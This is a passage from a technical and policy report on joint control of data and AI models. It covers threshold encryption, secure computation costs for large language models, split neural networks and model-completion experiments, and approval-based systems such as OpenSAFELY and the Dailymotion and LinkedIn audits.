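The joint key guarantees only that any site can block a result, because every site has to help decrypt it. Narasimhan writes that threshold keys "do not reduce what an approved output reveals", so the sites still need a rule for which results to decrypt.

The sites also need a way to tell what they are decrypting. An encrypted total looks like an encrypted score from a single site. If the aggregator sent out site 2's score and called it the total, sites 1 and 3 could unknowingly help decrypt it. Narasimhan assumes that the aggregator follows the procedure. Sites that don't want to rely on that assumption could each receive all three encrypted scores and check the addition themselves, which requires no secret key.

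Even a genuine total can reveal too much. With only three sites, any two that learn the total and share their scores with each other can subtract those scores to get the third site's. No encryption can prevent this, because all three sites agreed to release the total. The sites could add random noise to their scores, but in Narasimhan's experiments, noise strong enough to offer much protection disrupted the fitting.

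A party can also extract more than anyone meant to approve by sending repeated queries. Narasimhan gives the example of a hospital that sends encrypted measurements of four biomarkers to a laboratory and gets back a risk score. The laboratory's formula, which is a trade secret, multiplies each biomarker by a weight and adds a constant. The hospital can submit an invented patient whose values are all zero, which returns the constant, and then four more who each have a different biomarker set to one and the rest set to zero. Those five queries recovered the whole formula to within 1.2 × 10⁻¹³. In this example the hospital alone holds the decryption key. If the key were split between them, the laboratory could refuse requests, but the hospital could still recover the formula if the laboratory approved each request as it arrived.

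The sites also need to apply the rule quickly. No hospital committee will review 112 intermediate results, so in practice the sites would approve a procedure in advance and let software do the decrypting. A workable rule for the lymphoma study might allow only totals that include all three sites, for the five agreed measures, up to a fixed number of rounds. A program can check all of these conditions against a log, but people have to decide whether the finished model is safe to publish.

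### Cheating and collusion

Narasimhan's guarantees hold only if the parties are *honest but curious*, meaning they follow the procedure but try to learn what they can from the messages they see. Of the 62 systems Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 make the same assumption. Only four defend against *malicious* parties, who may send anything they like, and the other three are unclear.

Ana and Ben's example shows the difference. When they reveal the sum of 7 and 4, Ana announces her 14. Ben should announce 28, but says 29. Ana concludes that the answer is 12, while Ben knows it is 11. Similarly, a dishonest hospital in the lymphoma study could return a faulty partial decryption, and the result would be wrong without any error message.

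One defence is for the parties to share a check value along with each secret, equal to the secret multiplied by a random number that none of them knows. Ben would then have to alter the check value to match his false 29, and he could only guess how. Narasimhan cites Helen, a 2019 system that combines this style of computation with *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let a party prove that it followed the steps without showing its data. These protections add overhead, and they can't verify that a hospital entered true records.

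Protocols differ in how many parties can conspire before the protection fails. An *honest-majority* protocol is secure as long as more than half of the parties are honest. With three parties, it can withstand one dishonest party, but any two can combine what they hold and read everything. Under *all-but-one* security, a party's secrets stay safe even if all the others conspire, except for whatever the agreed output reveals. Additive sharing and the three-site key both give this protection against curious parties.

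Honest-majority protocols are popular because they are faster. Das and colleagues note that a third party who can be relied on not to collude makes the difficult steps between matrix multiplications much more efficient. For flow governance, the choice between honest-majority and all-but-one security determines whether each party has a real veto. Suppose the three parties are an AI developer, its cloud provider and an outside auditor. An honest-majority protocol protects the auditor's questions only if the developer and the cloud provider, who do business with each other, don't pool their shares. All-but-one security protects the questions even if they do, but it also lets any one of the three halt the computation.

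### What a language model costs

The lymphoma sites did nearly all their arithmetic on unencrypted records and used encryption only for addition. Running a language model is far more demanding because it takes billions of multiplications for every *token*, the word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes.

Das and colleagues collected published costs for models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, or weights, and extrapolated them to a model with 70 billion.

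| System | Who computes | Conditions | Time per token | Data exchanged per token | Projection for 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | Two parties, plus a dealer | Graphics processors (GPUs), preparation not counted | 23–38 seconds | 12–19 GB | 115 seconds, 58 GB |
| PUMA | Three parties that don't collude | Fast local network, all costs counted | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB | 27 minutes, 21 GB |
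| BumbleBee | Two parties | Ordinary processors, all costs counted | 832 seconds | 5.6 GB | 2.3 hours, 18 GB |

Without protection, a 70-billion-parameter model produces a token in tens of milliseconds. An evaluator using PUMA to get 100-token answers to 1,000 questions would wait about 190 days on a single set of machines.

SIGMA looks much the fastest partly because its time excludes preparation. It relies on a dealer who hands out single-use keys, which play a similar role to Ana and Ben's triples, and one pass through the model uses 255 to 419 GB of them. The newer *FuseFSS* (2026) reduces this burden, but it still needed 37 GB of prepared keys to process 128 tokens with BERT-large, a much smaller language model. With one GPU for each of two parties, that run took 3.0 seconds and 2.4 GB of messages, compared with 4.0 seconds and 2.8 GB for SIGMA on the same machines.

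Homomorphic encryption replaces most of the messages with heavy computation. Several papers in 2026 report times for Llama-3-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported taking 366 seconds to process a 128-token input on one H100, a powerful data-centre GPU. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 85 seconds for a prompt of the same length on one RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, and 22 seconds on eight.

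Those times are for reading a prompt. Writing the answer takes longer, because the model has to produce the tokens one at a time. *ROSETTA* (2026) reports 5.2 to 6.8 minutes per new token on one A100, an older data-centre GPU, and more than two hours on an ordinary processor. These figures are sums of the times for the model's separate parts.

Published times can differ widely even for the same method. *Cachemir* (2026) reports less than 100 seconds per token for Llama-3-8B on a GPU, but the method took more than eight minutes when ROSETTA's developers rebuilt it in their own software. Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 pairs of their 62 systems and found only one pair whose published results were directly comparable. Most of the other pairs conflicted on points such as security assumptions, how far they had altered the model or what their measurements included. Another 92 pairs showed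 no conflict but omitted details needed for a comparison. Published times are therefore a reasonable guide to whether a token takes seconds, minutes or hours, but a poor basis for ranking the systems.

The encrypted systems also fall short of joint control. They are designed to hide a user's prompt from the company that runs the model. In Fan and colleagues' system, only the user holds the key, and the server can read the model's weights. A group could replace the user's key with a joint one. But if the weights also had to be hidden, the server would need to multiply encrypted numbers by other encrypted numbers throughout, which is slower than multiplying them by weights it can read.

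A joint key would also complicate text generation. Normally the user decrypts each new token, which the model needs to choose the next one. With a joint key, a 200-token answer would require 200 joint decryptions. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) describes AR-HE, a system that avoids this by choosing each token and feeding it back into the model while it is still encrypted. Key holders using such a system could approve the finished answer once.

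So far this is very slow. On H100 GPUs, AR-HE took more than an hour to process the prompt and then 544 seconds per token with GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters. Much of the time goes on *bootstrapping*, an operation that refreshes encrypted numbers so that the computer can keep calculating with them. For Llama-3-8B, AR-HE's developers estimate that bootstrapping alone would take about 26 minutes per token.

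Cryptographic methods are quickly getting faster, but they aren't being run on larger models. According to Das and colleagues, the largest standard model run with full cryptographic protection has stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024, while the largest public models have passed a trillion. Bandwidth is one obstacle. Two organisations connected at 100 megabits per second would need between 24 and 77 minutes just to exchange the messages for one token of a 70-billion-parameter model, however fast their processors were.

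*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites benchmarks in which enclaves, by comparison, slow a computation by less than 7%, though their users have to trust the hardware. Today, cryptographic joint control is realistic for statistics and small models. Groups that want it for a large language model have to wait, accept an enclave, or protect only part of the computation.

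## Dividing a neural network between two owners

Joint control of a large model would take much less computation if its owners didn't have to hide every number from each other. A neural network works in *layers*, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before it into new ones. Two owners could take different layers, so that neither could run or train the whole network alone. Martic, Leike and colleagues tested this idea at DeepMind in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (2018). Their co-author Andrew Trask later led the work on structured transparency.

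They chose to split the network because encryption was too slow. By the estimates they cited, homomorphic encryption multiplied both computation and storage by more than 1,000. Secure multi-party computation multiplied computation by more than 24, and the parties had to exchange more than 16 bytes for every multiplication of two-byte numbers. These figures are from 2018, but encryption is still far too slow for training the largest models. With a split network, the owners compute on unencrypted numbers and only have to send each other the results where their parts meet.

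### One training step

Suppose Alice holds the first layer of a network and Bob holds the rest. For simplicity, each part has a single weight, 2 for Alice's and 4 for Bob's. They train on an example with input 3 and correct answer 20.

1. Alice multiplies the input by her weight and gets 6. A real layer produces a long list of such numbers, called *activations*.
2. She sends the 6 to Bob.
3. Bob multiplies it by his weight and gets 24, which is 4 too high. He then works backwards to find the *gradients*, which measure how strongly each number affects the error. His own weight has a gradient of 4 × 6 = 24, and Alice's activation has a gradient of 4 × 4 = 16.
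4. He sends the 16 to Alice.
5. Alice multiplies it by her input and gets 48, the gradient for her weight.

Both now lower their weights by a thousandth of the gradient, Alice to 1.952 and Bob to 3.976. The network's answer falls from 24 to about 23.3, closer to 20. Training repeats this step a huge number of times. To use the finished network, Alice sends Bob her activations and he completes the calculation.

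Either Alice or Bob can stop the work at any point, but Bob receives activations and may have to decide without knowing what question he is helping to answer. Alice sees the question but depends on Bob for the answer. They would still need some other way to agree on which uses to allow.

The exchange also reveals something about each part. If Bob knows that the input was 3, he can divide 6 by 3 to learn Alice's weight. He couldn't recover a real layer with one division, because it has thousands or millions of weights and does more than multiply. But the layer still isn't hidden the way a number is when it's split into random shares.

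### The price of rebuilding the missing part

Alice's veto lasts only as long as Bob can't replace her layer. Martic and colleagues call the task of replacing it the *model completion problem*. They assume that the attacker has everything except the missing weights, including all the training data, and ask how much training it would take to restore the network's original performance. Their measure, in slightly simplified notation, is:

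hardness(α) = inf E[ C(T′, ℓ_α) / C(T, ℓ_α) ], over all T′ in 𝒯

- T is the original training procedure.
- T′ is a procedure for retraining the network after the attacker has filled the gap with fresh random weights.
- 𝒯 is the set of retraining procedures the attacker could use. It includes starting again from scratch, so the hardness can't exceed 1.
- α is the share of the original progress that the attacker wants back, from 0 for an untrained network to 1 for full performance.
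- ℓ_α is the *loss*, or level of error, that corresponds to α. It equals α × ℓ* + (1 − α) × ℓ₀, where ℓ* is the best loss the original network reached and ℓ₀ is its loss before training.
- C is the number of training steps a procedure takes to reach that loss.
- E is the average over repeated runs, because training involves chance.
- inf, short for infimum, picks out the lowest value, which belongs to the fastest procedure.

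For example, suppose a network got every answer wrong before training and 40% wrong at its best. Bob loses access to Alice's layer and tries two ways of replacing it. The first takes an average of 40,000 steps to regain full performance and the second takes 100,000, so only the first counts.

| Bob's aim | Target error | Original training | Fastest retraining | Hardness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full performance (α = 1) | 40% | 100,000 steps | 40,000 steps | 0.4 |
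| Half the progress (α = 0.5) | 70% | 10,000 steps | 800 steps | 0.08 |

The measure is the number of retraining steps divided by the number of steps first needed to reach the same level. The 0.08 in the second row therefore means that retraining took 8% of 10,000 steps, which is less than 1% of the full training run.

### What the experiments found

Martic and colleagues trained five kinds of network, reset one part of each to random weights and counted the steps needed to recover. AlexNet and ResNet50 classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. The other three are *reinforcement learning* agents, which learn by trial and error. A3C and Rainbow play Atari video games, and IMPALA performs tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of simulated 3D worlds.

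They tried up to four ways of retraining. The simplest, retraining the whole network, was usually the fastest. They also tried freezing the surviving weights and training only the new ones, which sometimes worked better. They tried two other methods only on A3C. Putting extra layers in the gap was worse, and choosing the random weights differently made no clear difference.

| Network | Cost of regaining full performance, as a share of original training |
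|---|---|
| AlexNet | 39–44% |
| ResNet50 | 34–36% |
| A3C | 11–66% |
| Rainbow, without its old experience | 70–71% |
| Rainbow, with its old experience | 39–52% |
| IMPALA | 39–51% |

Each range runs from the easiest part to the hardest, and its endpoints are medians of several runs with the faster of the two main methods. The paper summarizes the results as about 40% in many settings.

Partial recovery often took much less training. Regaining 80% of AlexNet's progress took 8% to 22% of the training originally needed to get that far, and for ResNet50 it took 1% to 8%. For IMPALA, this share was about the same for regaining half its progress as for regaining all of it.

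The number of missing weights hardly affected how difficult they were to replace. AlexNet's first layer has about 35,000 weights and its largest has nearly 17 million, but replacing either took about 40% of the original training. In A3C, the first layer was the hardest to replace, although it holds less than 1% of the weights. A later layer with 93% of the weights was half as hard to replace. If two owners each hold half the weights, one may therefore have a much stronger veto than the other.

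The Rainbow agent keeps a record of its last million moves and their results. An attacker with the fully trained agent's record could replace the first layer using 52% of the original training compute, compared with 71% without it. The record helps because an agent with a missing layer plays badly and can't easily produce good examples for itself. For joint owners of such an agent, controlling the training records is therefore part of controlling the model.

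### Why 40% is a ceiling

These figures are upper bounds on security, because a faster method than the best one Martic and colleagues tried would lower them. The researchers thought it likely that much faster methods existed. They also warned that a real attacker might have saved earlier activations or be able to add training data. Bob, for instance, receives the output of Alice's layer at every step, which indicates what a replacement should do.

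In one of the AlexNet results, regaining 90% of the network's progress took half the original amount of training, whichever layer was missing. The retraining schedule probably explains this figure better than anything about the missing layers does, because the researchers cut the size of the adjustments after 30,000 batches of photographs instead of the original 60,000. An attacker could choose a different schedule.

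The study assumes the attacker has all the training data, which a real partner might not have. An attacker with only half the network and none of the data could need more resources.

Even if the 40% figure were exact, some partners could afford to pay it. Suppose two companies share the cost of training a model equally and then fall out. Each has already paid 50% of the cost, so either could probably afford another 40% to replace the other's part, and would then have a complete model for less than a rival would pay to train one from scratch. The protection works best against a thief who steals one part and has little computing power. With secret sharing, someone who holds only one share learns nothing from it, however much they spend.

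### Language models are easier to patch

The 2018 study included no language models, but its results for ResNet50 give reason for concern about them. ResNet50, like modern language models, is a *residual network*, in which each block of layers adds a correction to the numbers passing through instead of replacing them. Much of the information therefore still gets through if a block is missing.

Later work confirms that language models tolerate missing parts. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) describes removing later layers from seven models. After brief retraining, the models predicted the next word nearly as well as before. In *All is Not Lost*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied how to recover when computers fail during training and a group of consecutive layers is lost. They replaced the missing group with a weighted average of the neighbouring groups and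 continued training, using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. For the first and last groups, this worked only if the neighbouring groups had been trained beforehand to stand in for them.

Retraining a damaged model restores some abilities better than others. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed two of the 16 blocks from a small Llama model. The model lost all its ability to call software tools correctly and 93% of its score in mathematics. Retraining on at most a few million tokens, a tiny amount for a language model, restored its average score across six abilities to about 83% of the original, though mathematics recovered slowly. The intact model had written the training examples, so an attacker would need a supply of its answers or some substitute.

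A partner who holds a few middle layers of a language model therefore has a weak veto over using it for ordinary writing, and perhaps a stronger one over using it for tasks that demand more skill. This evidence comes from small models, and none of these researchers tried to restore full performance regardless of the resources required, so it doesn't provide a figure to compare with the 40%.

### Keeping the most valuable part

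In *SLIP*, Microsoft researchers Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024) looked for a part of the model that would be harder to replace. They wanted a company to be able to run its language model on cheap machines it doesn't trust, such as customers' laptops, without letting anyone copy the model. The company keeps a small, vital part of the weights on a secure server, and the untrusted machine does most of the computation.

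SLIP divides the weights inside a layer. Any table of weights is a sum of simple patterns that can be ranked by strength. For certain important layers, the company keeps the strongest patterns and gives the rest to the machine. In tests on three language models, removing fewer than ten patterns from one layer could make a model's predictions useless.

The company also hides the activations it sends. Suppose a weight of 7 is split into 5 for the company and 2 for the machine, the activation is 3, and all arithmetic is modulo 31.

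1. The company picks a random mask, say 10, and works out 2 × 10 = 20 in advance.
2. It sends the machine 3 + 10 = 13.
3. The machine returns 2 × 13 = 26.
4. The company subtracts the 20 and gets 6, which is the machine's share of the answer.
5. It adds its own share, 5 × 3 = 15, and gets 21, the same as 7 × 3.

The random mask hides the activation from the machine. Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025) proved in *SLIP-SEC* that the masked messages reveal nothing about the company's weights beyond what the model's answers do. They also added a check that has only a tiny probability of missing false results from the machine. The masks must be freshly generated, not built from a small, fixed stock. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) broke the protection of related systems that use such a stock to save time, although they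 didn't attack SLIP itself.

The proof covers the messages but assumes that the machine's part of the model is of little use for rebuilding the whole model. Refael and colleagues call this a hypothesis, and tested it by retraining the exposed part of Phi-2, a small language model, on a public dataset. Retraining failed to restore the model when the exposed part did 92% to 97.5% of the computing, but restoring it became easier as the company exposed more. This is a weaker test than the one in 2018, which assumed an attacker with all the original training data. SLIP also isn't designed to prevent someone from imitating the model using only its answers.

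SLIP is faster than encryption. In a simulation of a simplified Llama 2 model, the secure server did only 1.5% of the operations, and sending data took about a third of the total time. But SLIP covers only the use of a finished model, and it gives control only to the company. The company has to keep the original versions of the important layers to prepare its masks, so the machine's owner can't veto what the company does.

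### Private text in the exchange

Other researchers use a split to protect data. *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) examines an arrangement in which one party owns a language model and the other has private text for training it further. The data owner runs the first and last parts of the model, and the model's owner runs the large middle part. The text itself never leaves the data owner's computers.

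The activations and gradients that pass between the two owners can reveal the text. *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (2026) cites attacks that recovered private words from both. It also warns that testing the activations alone can't show that the gradients are safe. In 2018, Martic and colleagues asked only whether one owner could rebuild the other's weights, so a split that passed their test could still expose the training data.

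Joint control is also weak here, because the model's owner still has the original first and last parts and lacks only the changes that the new training made to them. Replacing those changes is probably much easier than rebuilding a layer from scratch.

### Weights that stop fitting together

Martic and colleagues suggested designing networks so that a missing part would be harder to replace. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) has a similar aim and proposes making stolen parts go out of date. In its scenario, a large group of strangers train a model together over the internet and share the income. Each holds only a few layers, but a thief could leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every layer.

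Their defence is to keep changing the weights without changing what the model does. Suppose two neighbouring holders have the weights 3 and 4, which together multiply any input by 12. They agree to double the first and halve the second, which gives 6 and 2. Later they multiply the first by 5 and divide the second by 5, which gives 30 and 0.4. The product is still 12, but a thief who copied the 6 before the second change and the 0.4 after it would get 2.4. The real system does this with large random matrices, which the holders discard after each change.

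The method added about 3% to the running time of a model with 1 billion parameters when it made a change every 30 seconds. Long and colleagues then took all the layers of such a model from different moments and retrained them to try to make them work together. The retraining took at least 60% of the computing needed to train a model from scratch to the same standard. As in 2018, the figure depends on the methods tried. They also describe a shortcut that would need almost no computing under the right conditions, but they consider it impractical and easy to block. All the tests ran on a single machine, and the design assumes that most participants are honest.

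This protects the group against theft but gives no individual holder a veto. Several participants hold copies of each part, so the model keeps running when one of them leaves. To stop it, everyone with a copy of the same part would have to withdraw together, and the system is designed so that they don't know which part they hold. Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could inspect the complete weights for safety or switch the model off, and that people running harmful services might welcome this. They propose that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour and enforce rules on its use.

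## Approved code on data the researcher never sees

Splitting a key, a number or a neural network prevents any one party from holding all of it. Often, however, one party already holds the data, as hospitals hold patient records and websites hold logs, and a researcher who wants a few statistics from it doesn't need to split anything. The researcher can send code to the keeper of the data, who decides whether to run it and returns only the results. The code runs at ordinary speed, and researchers in England use this method on tens of millions of medical records. Its weakness is that the keeper can refuse any request.

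### Medical records that stay in place

Nearly all family doctors (GPs) in England keep their patients' records on systems run by two companies, TPP and Optum. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine developed OpenSAFELY, software that works inside these companies' data centres, for NHS England, which runs the country's public health service. Nab, Schaffer and colleagues (2024) report in *OpenSAFELY* that the software covers more than 99% of England's population. TPP's part alone included 25 million people in one study, *Impact of COVID-19 on recorded blood pressure screening and hypertension management*.

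A typical service of this kind removes names from the records and lets approved researchers browse them remotely. But a record without a name can still identify someone with a rare disease or an unusual family. OpenSAFELY's users therefore never see individual records. They write their code elsewhere, the software runs it where the records are stored, and they see only totals, tables and graphs.

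Until 2025 the service accepted only projects related to COVID-19. *NHS OpenSAFELY* (2025), a leaflet for patients, reports 200 approved projects and more than 90 published papers. In June 2025 the health secretary, Wes Streeting, issued legal instructions, called Directions, that opened the service to other medical research. *Summary of NHS OpenSAFELY data analytics service pilot directions 2025* (Gray, 2025) describes this expansion as a pilot that ends on 31 March 2027 unless the health secretary extends it. Applications opened in February 2026.

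### A bowel cancer study, from application to release

One application came from a University of Nottingham team that wants to improve a risk score for bowel cancer, taking account of ethnicity among other things. The score is based on a test for traces of blood in stool samples, which doctors use to help decide which patients to investigate for the disease.

A research project needs approval from an NHS ethics committee before it can use OpenSAFELY, according to NHS England's *OpenSAFELY COVID-19 and Data Analytics services*. The Bennett Institute checks that the application is complete and feasible, and NHS England then decides whether to approve it, according to the institute's *OpenSAFELY news you can apply to do non covid research from today* (2026). Each project costs £25,000 a year. Of this, £15,000 covers use of the system and the rest covers handling the application, the data and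 the administration, according to NHS England's *How to access the OpenSAFELY analytics platform*.

NHS England also asks doctors for advice. On 3 August 2026 it sent the Nottingham application to representatives of the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), the GPs' professional body. The minutes, NHS England's *Profession Advisory Group (PAG)* (2026), show that they supported it eight days later. They asked NHS England to confirm that the plan to exclude patients with a national opt-out had come from the ethics review, because the service doesn't normally require this exclusion. The RCGP's representative declared a link with the University of Nottingham.

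NHS England had promised its first applicants a decision by 31 May. Nottingham appears to have been among them, judging by its reference number (AOS-2026-1001). If so, the process was running more than two months late.

The remaining steps are the same for every approved study. The team writes a query in ehrQL, a language designed to be readable by people with little technical knowledge. The query might select every adult who took the test in 2025, with their age, ethnicity, result and any later cancer diagnosis. The software then generates *dummy data*, a kind of mock asset with invented patients in the same format, which the team uses to write and test its analysis.

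The dummy data contain nothing taken from real records, so the code can't reveal anything about a patient and the team can publish it freely. But the invented patients' test results have no real connection with whether they have cancer. The team can't learn from them whether the risk score works, or even whether the real records contain enough cases to study.

The team submits the finished code through a website called OpenSAFELY Jobs, which is the only route to the real records. Software in the suppliers' data centres extracts the records the query specifies and runs the analysis on them. The team can view the resulting tables and graphs on a remote desktop but can't copy them elsewhere. If the team wants to publish any of them, a person first checks that they don't reveal anything about individual patients, then releases them.

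The website also keeps a public log of everything that has run on the real records, so a researcher who tests twenty hypotheses and reports only the one that worked leaves evidence of the other tests. The team may keep its code private during development, but must publish it with the results, and in any case within 12 months of first running it.

Nab and colleagues found that all 59 papers completed by January 2024 had shared their code. In medical research as a whole, fewer than 0.5% of papers do, and that percentage has hardly changed even though more journals now ask for code. This is good evidence for making publication of the code a condition of running it.

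A paper also needs a review before publication. OpenSAFELY's *Contributorship and content guidance* gives authors a standard sentence stating that the Bennett Institute and the Department of Health and Social Care reviewed the work.

### Whose agreement OpenSAFELY needs

For a study like Nottingham's, the ethics committee and NHS England each have a veto, while the doctors' representatives only advise. The rule is stricter for using the records for public health or for planning and buying health services, because the health department, NHS England, the BMA and the RCGP must all agree.

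Whoever classifies a project therefore also decides who can veto it. At the same August meeting, the doctors considered an application from the London Borough of Camden to develop measures of end-of-life care for local public health teams. They welcomed it as a way to inform policy, but the form listed it as "health surveillance", a category that doesn't need agreement from all four bodies. That may well be the right category, and the doctors didn't object to it.

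GP practices are legally the controllers of their patients' records, but they have no right to refuse the new arrangement. *GPs instructed to make anonymised patient data available for research*, a July 2025 article in the GP magazine Pulse, reported that the law gave practices six weeks to review and comply with it. The BMA's GP committee added that nobody could use a practice's data until the practice had signalled its approval, so a practice that does nothing may keep its records out for a time. One GP commented under the article that it was hard to see how doctors could be controllers with no control over who used the data.

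Patients can register a "type 1" opt-out with their practice, and the service leaves out their records, with some exceptions. OpenSAFELY's *Projects* explains that the first 155 projects could include these patients under emergency powers, and that 97 projects still running in June 2023 could continue to do so after the rule changed. The 2025 Directions also allow a public health project to include them if the approving bodies agree.

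Even so, the BMA, the RCGP and medConfidential, which campaigns for the privacy of medical records, all support OpenSAFELY. The BMA's GP committee told Pulse that a key reason was the system's transparency, which lets doctors find out what a research project did even if they can't veto it.

The health secretary can change the rules, and did so in 2025 to turn a pandemic service into a general one. According to the patient leaflet, the BMA and the RCGP will have to agree to further changes, such as using the system to identify people at risk of falls. Another GP commenting on the article asked who would approve requests after the government abolished NHS England and absorbed it into the health department. Unless the rule changed, one organisation would then hold two of the four vetoes over public health projects.

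Patients also have to trust the people who run the system. TPP's developers start the automated process that replaces patients' identities with codes. *Ursodeoxycholic acid and severe COVID-19 outcomes in a cohort study*, a paper based on OpenSAFELY data, explains that some Bennett Institute staff under contract to NHS England can access the resulting tables of individual records to develop the software. Software and access rules keep researchers away from those tables, but the organisations in charge could change them. A split key or a number divided into shares would not depend on those organisations in this way.

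### The Dailymotion audit

In March 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. New Zealand and France responded by bringing governments and technology companies together in the Christchurch Call, which aims to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. A New Zealand government report had found that online content helped radicalise the attacker, so the members also wanted to know what recommendation algorithms were promoting.

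In 2022 New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter started an initiative to develop tools for third-party audits, and worked with OpenMined to build them. A case study on the UK government's website, *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, describes the first phase, which ended in November 2023. Four outside researchers used OpenMined's PySyft software to send code to LinkedIn and to the French video site Dailymotion.

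*Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of whether Dailymotion's recommendation algorithms amplified suggestive videos. Dailymotion supplied 10 million records of its recommendations, including each video's view count, the algorithm that had recommended it and a "suggestiveness score", the company's own measure of sexual and violent content. Dailymotion's data governance team reviewed each of the researchers' queries by hand.

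Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, summarise the answer as no, at least for highly suggestive videos. Wagh and colleagues add that the main algorithm, which handled 77% of the traffic, recommended videos at every level of suggestiveness, while two others recommended only videos that scored below 0.5. They suspect the company separated the content to satisfy advertisers or regulators, but the data alone couldn't confirm a motive. The audit also found that the top 10% of videos received 75% of the main algorithm's recommendations, while the equivalent figure at LinkedIn was 25%.

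These are real findings about a working system, but they provide little information about extremism, the initiative's original concern, because a score that combines sex and violence can't distinguish a terrorist's video from a horror film trailer.

LinkedIn's mock data followed a bell curve, but the real data had many extreme values, so analyses that worked on the mock data ran into problems on the real data. The researchers had to send further requests just to learn what the real data were like. LinkedIn could process these requests automatically because it used *differential privacy*, a method that adds random noise to results so that one person's data barely affect them. Its software also enforced a fixed limit on how much the answers could reveal. Where a person has to approve each request, as at Dailymotion, every surprise in the data requires another round of review.

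### When a company approves its own audit

Dailymotion's control over the code protected its users' data well, but the company could also refuse any question. Beers and Toner point out that owners had the same right in every use of OpenMined's system up to then. A company could approve the harmless questions, reject the damaging ones and then advertise that it had welcomed outside auditors. A think tank called interface describes the use of audits to legitimise a platform's practices as "audit-washing".

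There is no sign that Dailymotion did this. It volunteered, and it allowed a comparison in which LinkedIn looked better. But the results don't show whether Dailymotion turned down other questions.

An independent approver would keep the party with something to hide from choosing the questions. Beers and Toner want legislation as a backstop and cite the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in the United States. Under that bill, the National Science Foundation, a government research funder, would vet projects, and social media companies would have to give approved researchers access to internal information. Financial auditors have a legal right to the information they need, as the Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* notes, but AI has no equivalent.

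The company would still need a way to object to code that exposed its users. One solution would be to let it object only on privacy or security grounds and have an outsider judge whether the objection was genuine.

OpenSAFELY has only part of this independence. NHS England has little reason to fear the result of a bowel cancer study, but it also decides whether to approve studies of how well the health service performs, and the health department reviews papers before publication. The ethics committee and the doctors' bodies are more independent, but neither can make NHS England approve a study. Adding more vetoes protects patients' data better but makes an unwelcome study easier to block. Protecting such a study requires someone with the power to approve it over the data keeper's objection.

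Deadlines matter because a company can also refuse by never answering. The PySyft case study lists as a benefit that data owners can review code "on their own time, at their own pace", but this could stop an audit. A deadline needs a consequence. Running the code unread would endanger the people in the data, so an unanswered request could go to an independent body instead. OpenSAFELY's first applicants had a date for a decision but no announced consequence if NHS England missed it.

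OpenSAFELY has a strong public log, which lets outsiders check what the keeper has approved. But the log covers only code that has run, so rejected studies never appear in it. In an audit of a company, the rejected requests might be the most informative entries, especially with the company's reasons attached. The minutes of OpenSAFELY's advisory group of doctors partly fill this gap by naming each application and giving the doctors' opinion, so NHS England would find it awkward to drop a study the doctors had supported.

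None of these reforms would prove that a company had supplied its data honestly. Researchers who never see the records can't easily tell whether the company removed some before the audit. Beers and Toner mention possible future checks against companies that delete records or substitute a different model for the one they use.

### What a reviewer can learn from the code

Code specifies more precisely than a promise which data go in, what happens to them and what comes out, and a reviewer can compare this with the applicant's stated purpose. If the code for a bowel cancer study retrieved patients' sexual histories, a reviewer would have good reason to query it.

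The purpose of a query and the recipients of its results have to come from the application. The 2025 Directions therefore require NHS England to publish each query's purpose and the organisations involved, as well as the code.

Reading code is a poor way to find out whether it works. Nab and colleagues cite a review of code from more than 2,000 studies in which 74% of the files written in R, a statistical language, failed to run, and 56% still failed after the reviewers fixed common problems. OpenSAFELY keeps old versions of the software it uses, so a reviewer can rerun a study's code on dummy data and check that it does what its authors describe. A rerun can reveal a crash or a missing step, but not whether the analysis suits the real patients.

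Some errors lie outside the code. The doctors who reviewed Camden's project knew that the government had stopped paying practices to keep a register of patients receiving end-of-life care. Practices might therefore record less of this care even if they provided just as much. A program that counted the records correctly could then report a decline in care that never happened. The doctors also warned that the official list of codes, designed for calculating payments, left out many patients who needed such care. A programmer without their experience would probably have missed both problems.

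The risk to privacy can also depend on results that the reviewer isn't looking at. TPP's part of the database is rebuilt every week. Suppose a query counts the patients with a rare disease in one area, and the total rises from 40 to 41 in a week when only one new patient registered there. Anyone who sees both totals and knows who registered can work out that patient's diagnosis, although the code didn't change and neither total reveals anything alone. A reviewer who checks outputs one at a time could easily miss this. LinkedIn's fixed limit addresses the problem better because it applies to all the answers together.

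Other consequences depend on how people use the results. The doctors supported Nottingham's plan to include ethnicity in the risk score because it could make the test more accurate for everyone, but they said patients might mistake it for discrimination unless the team explained it clearly. They also warned Camden not to treat all emergency visits by dying patients as a burden to reduce, since hospital is the best place for some of these patients.

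Once the Nottingham team publishes a better risk score, GPs could use it to find tumours earlier, and an insurer could use it to raise prices for the people most at risk.

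## AI evaluations that both sides must approve

Dailymotion's approval was enough to run the auditors' code because only Dailymotion had a secret to protect. When both sides have secrets, as in many evaluations of commercial AI models, each wants a veto over the code, because a program written by the other could expose its secrets. OpenMined tested joint approval with public stand-ins for the secrets in 2024 and with real secrets in 2026.

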